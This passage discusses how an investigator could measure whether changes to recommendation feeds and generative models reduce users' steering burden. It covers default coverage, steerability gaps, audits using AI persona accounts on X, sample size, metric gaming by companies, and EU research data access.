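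Next, the investigator needs to ask people what they want rather than infer it from their behaviour, and it seems best to ask about specific items. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied a prompt on the film site MovieLens that asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. These guesses correlated at 0.69 with members' later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and at most 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained. Members' earlier guesses about other films added nothing detectable, so an investigator probably can't ask about tastes once and reuse the answers.

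But Rob might give a betting clip four stars at midnight and regret watching it the next day, so it would be better to ask him then whether he wants more like it.

People can also use a rating scale differently after thinking about what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants described their ideal feed in an interview, then rated posts from the resulting feed and a baseline feed at the same time. They approved of 56% of posts in the new feed and 50% in the baseline. The baseline posts let the researchers check whether the interview had shifted people's ratings. An investigator could include a fixed set of posts in every round for the same purpose.

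To measure default service, each person could use a fresh account for two weeks without trying to influence it. Ines would find this hard, because she now flicks past betting clips out of habit. For people like her, researchers could use the technique Kaplan and colleagues developed for TikTok to replay the viewing history of someone with similar tastes who doesn't steer.

People then steer their feeds as they like for a few months. The investigator records how many minutes they spend steering, how many attempts they make, whether they give up, and how well the feed serves them at the end. The results must include those who give up, or the average will describe only the people for whom steering worked. Some studies fix the time instead. In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), a test of film recommendations that people can adjust in plain language, participants had eight minutes with each version. Fixing the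 time makes the results easy to compare but hides who would have stopped after one minute.

People can make more attempts with less effort. *DimSteer* (2026) tested sliders that adjust the style of AI-written text. Its 16 participants typically made 4.5 changes per task with the sliders and 3.5 by rewriting prompts, but their median effort rating on a seven-point scale was 2 with the sliders and 6 with prompts. Some work also comes later, and a one-hour test would miss most of it. *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025), a study of feed controls on the social network Bluesky, describes a "preference debt" that builds up when people react to posts with quick taps and later have to clean up rules that no longer suit them.

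After the change, the investigator repeats all of this and compares the results with those of a control group that still has the old feed. Suppose default service rises by 18 points for people with the new feed and by 5 for the control group, perhaps because the videos got better everywhere. The change then accounts for only 13 of the 18 points. The control group also allows for practice, since people who have taken the test once know where the buttons are. Where possible, the investigator should assign whole communities to the new or old feed, because one person's steering can affect another's feed.

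### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. Service runs from 0 to 100. A feed with no personalisation scores $U = 40$, and the best feed that anyone could get from the app scores $B = 80$. If default service is $D$, default coverage is the share of the possible improvement that people get without any effort:

$$\text{default coverage} = \frac{D-U}{B-U}.$$

The company raises default service from 50 to 68, so default coverage rises from 25% to 70%. The last column shows a false success, in which the default stays the same and less skilled users give up.

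| | Before | Real success | False success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default service | 50 | 68 | 50 |
| Default coverage | 25% | 70% | 25% |
| Skilled users: minutes a month | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Skilled users: final service | 74 | 76 | 74 |
| Less skilled users: minutes a month | 25 | 6 | 3 |
| Less skilled users: final service | 56 | 71 | 51 |
| Service gap | 18 | 5 | 23 |

Before the change, less skilled users work two and a half times as long as skilled users and gain a quarter as much. After the real success, less skilled users get a better feed with no work (68) than they used to get with 25 minutes of work (56).

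If the two groups are the same size, average effort falls by 71% in the real success and by 63% in the false one. The company could truthfully announce either figure. Giving up may be sensible for people who were getting only 6 points for 25 minutes' work. But the company has taken on none of that work, and the service gap has grown from 18 to 23.

It may be tempting to report the developer's share of the gain that people end up with. If final service is $F$, that share is

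$$\frac{D-U}{F-U}.$$

Before the change, the company's share is 10/34, or 29%, for skilled users and 10/16, or 63%, for less skilled ones. Both groups get the same 10 points from the company, and the share is higher for less skilled users only because their own steering achieved so little. After the false success, the share for less skilled users rises to 91%, slightly more than the 90% it reaches after the real one. Default coverage avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how well people steer.

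### What the developer pays

The developer's costs have to be counted along with users' time. In the real success, the average user saves 12.5 minutes a month, or 2.5 hours a year, worth $67.50 at the $27 an hour that Sunstein uses. Suppose the developer spends $2 per user on engineering and $0.50 on surveys, and loses $5 in advertising because people watch less. It has taken on $7.50 to save users $67.50, so most of the cost has disappeared. If it had instead paid staff $67.50 per user to adjust feeds by hand, the whole cost would have moved to the developer.

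The false success looks excellent on costs alone, because users save about $59 a year and the developer pays nothing. The investigator therefore has to report service as well as costs.

Lost engagement is the hardest part to estimate, and a company that wants to avoid a new duty has a reason to exaggerate it. The loss may be small. In CTRL-Rec, satisfaction rose from 4.9 to 5.7 when people could adjust recommendations in plain language as well as with ordinary filters. They liked 16% of the recommended films, compared with 14% with filters alone, but the difference was not significant. Eight-minute sessions can't show how a company's revenue would change over a year, so an investigator would need the company's own long-running experiments.

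### Steerability scores

Researchers who study generative models have their own measures of how well people can steer them. *ArtWhisperer* (2023), an early study of image models, noted that there was no agreed way to measure this. Any such measure has to separate what a model can't produce from what it can produce but people can't get it to. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) calls the first the producibility gap and the second the steerability gap. In the invented example, no user can get above 80, so the last 20 points are a producibility gap. Before the change, the steerability gap is 6 points for skilled users and 24 for less skilled ones. After the real success, it falls to 4 and 9.

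To measure the steerability gap alone, Vafa and colleagues had each model generate a picture and then asked people to recreate it with the same model in five attempts. Because the model had already produced the picture, any shortfall came from the steering, whereas in Jahani and colleagues' experiment the model may have been unable to produce the target. Across the ten image models Vafa and colleagues tested, other people judged 60% of the results unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

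Much of the progress people made may have been luck. A language model that rewrote their first prompt without seeing the target achieved 52% of the human improvement in the same number of attempts. Feed studies need a similar comparison, such as a control group whose button does nothing, as in Mozilla's YouTube experiment.

Vafa and colleagues also tested a system that suggested variations on a picture and let people choose the one closest to the target. When the system was trained to make useful suggestions, results improved more than twice as much as when people rewrote their prompts. The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so the method is more useful now than the scores.

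A steering attempt can also change things the person wanted to keep. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, treat a text as a point whose coordinates are qualities such as formality and length. Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^*$ what the user wants and $\hat z$ what the model returns. The steering error is the distance $\lVert z^*-\hat z\rVert$, which has two parts. Miscalibration means going too far or not far enough in the requested direction, from $z_0$ to $z^*$. Side effects are changes in other directions.

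Suppose Rob wants a letter to his landlord to be 0.4 more formal and no longer than before. The assistant makes it 0.3 more formal and 0.4 longer. The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.4^2}$, or about 0.41. Miscalibration is 0.1 out of the 0.4 he asked for, or 25%. The side effect is the 0.4 change in length. The text moved a total distance of 0.5, so the ratio of side effect to distance is 0.8. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the model that did best on side effects had a median ratio of 0.72. A feed can also have side effects, for example if it drops football highlights when Rob asks for less betting.

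Chang and colleagues gave unusual requests, such as "more formal but shorter", the same weight as common ones. An investigator should do the same, because a score based on typical requests would overlook people with rare tastes. The researchers also found that prompt engineering didn't help, but picking the best of many attempts did. Users who make those attempts themselves do the extra work. If the system makes them instead, the developer pays for the computing, but the system still needs a way to identify which attempt the user would prefer.

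For recommenders, *User-Controllable Recommendation via Counterfactual Retrospective and Prospective Explanations* (2023) measures what share of a person's past behaviour the system would have to forget before its recommendations changed as intended. In *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave software agents a limited number of rounds to make a simulated recommender show them certain items. After 20 rounds, the agents had found about 20% of the war films but under 7% of film noir. Even after 200 rounds, the best method levelled off at about 55% of all targets.

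All these scores measure what steering can achieve, so a system could do well on them and still serve Rob badly. They are most useful alongside default coverage, with separate results for skilled and less skilled users.

### Audits with AI agents

Testing real people repeatedly is expensive, and the artificial accounts in most audits follow simple scripts. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run the accounts instead. They wrote 14 personas based on US census data and a survey of political types, and planned 80 accounts on X for each, or 1,120 in total. GPT-4o read every post in character and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

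Accounts with the same persona had the same instructions, but some gave X different information about the user. A quarter had a different birth date, a quarter had a display name suggesting another gender, and a quarter connected from another location. Differences between their feeds would therefore show how X responded to that information. Each account had eight sessions a day in November 2024, half on the algorithmic feed and half on the chronological one.

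The algorithmic feed showed 39% more toxic posts than the chronological feed. The increase was 80% for left-leaning personas, but there was no clear difference for right-leaning ones. Age, gender and location had little effect on average. Only two of 18 average effects were statistically significant, and neither was after correcting for the number of tests. But when the researchers examined each persona separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. The same signal seemed to push the feed in different directions for different personas, so an audit that reported only averages could miss unequal treatment.

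These results are exploratory. The main text says that all 1,120 accounts were deployed, but an appendix says that failed verifications left 826. That leaves about 15 accounts per combination of persona and signal, instead of 20. The sample also had no persona from the survey's politically disengaged type, which makes up 15% of American adults and has an unusually high share of low-income people. The agents had instructions to react to at least one post in five, which makes them more active than someone who just scrolls.

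The design also holds behavior constant, so it can show whether X treats a 70-year-old differently from a 25-year-old who behaves identically, but not whether 70-year-olds get worse feeds because they steer less. Researchers could instead give agents the same interests and profile but different habits, some like Ines's and some like Rob's. This would be an inexpensive way to check every month whether the default service had gotten worse. However, agents don't get tired or regret anything, so measuring the burden of steering requires studying people.

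### Sample size, gaming and privacy

Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. An investigator then needs about 300 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point fall in the service gap, as in the real success. These people form four groups of about 75: skilled and less skilled users, with and without the change. Detecting a 5-point fall takes about 2,000 people in total. Measuring the same people before the change can reduce these numbers.

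A pop-up survey is a bad way to find people who never touch the controls, because they may well be the same people who ignore prompts. In Chen and colleagues' study, MovieLens members ignored 98.8% of the prompts, and only 551 of the 26,020 guesses they did give led to a later rating that the researchers could use. The investigator should recruit and pay a panel instead.

A company could also raise its score without improving its service. Vafa and colleagues showed that an image model becomes easier to steer when it can produce fewer different pictures. In the invented example, if the company removed so many good videos that the best attainable feed fell from 80 to 60, default coverage would double to 50% even though the default feed still scored 50. The investigator should therefore fix both ends of the scale before the change and report the raw scores as well.

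A company that knew who was on the panel could give those people better feeds. Keeping their names secret prevents this and also protects their privacy, which matters because a betting firm would pay well for a list of people with poor self-control. The investigator should store the questionnaire answers separately from the feeds and avoid publishing results for very small groups.

### Access to companies' data

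A panel can show what its members see, but only the company knows how often everyone else uses a control or what its own experiments found. In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers studying systemic risks request such data from very large platforms. The article now partly covers assistants, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

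The process has been slow. By May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests but received no data, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). That month the European Commission met platforms to help move the first requests forward, according to its *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In September there were still no approvals, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller. Applicants must be free of commercial interests, meet strict security standards, and show that they can't get the data any other way.

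DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok's data on the day the system opened and waited about 80 working days for an answer. The application did not meet five of seven conditions, including proof of data security. Some of these conditions protect users, but a company could change its feed several times before a researcher met them all.

Researchers in Britain also face significant barriers to getting social media data, according to Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*. X ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta shut its research tool CrowdTangle a year later. Meta has agreed in a legal settlement to set default time limits for American teenagers, and Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, asks who will be able to check whether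 new protections like these work.

The control group is the hardest part of the test to arrange without the company's help, because the company decides who gets the new feed. Sometimes the law creates one by accident. The Dutch court's orders against Meta applied only in the Netherlands, so researchers who had recruited panels there and in Belgium beforehand could have compared the two.
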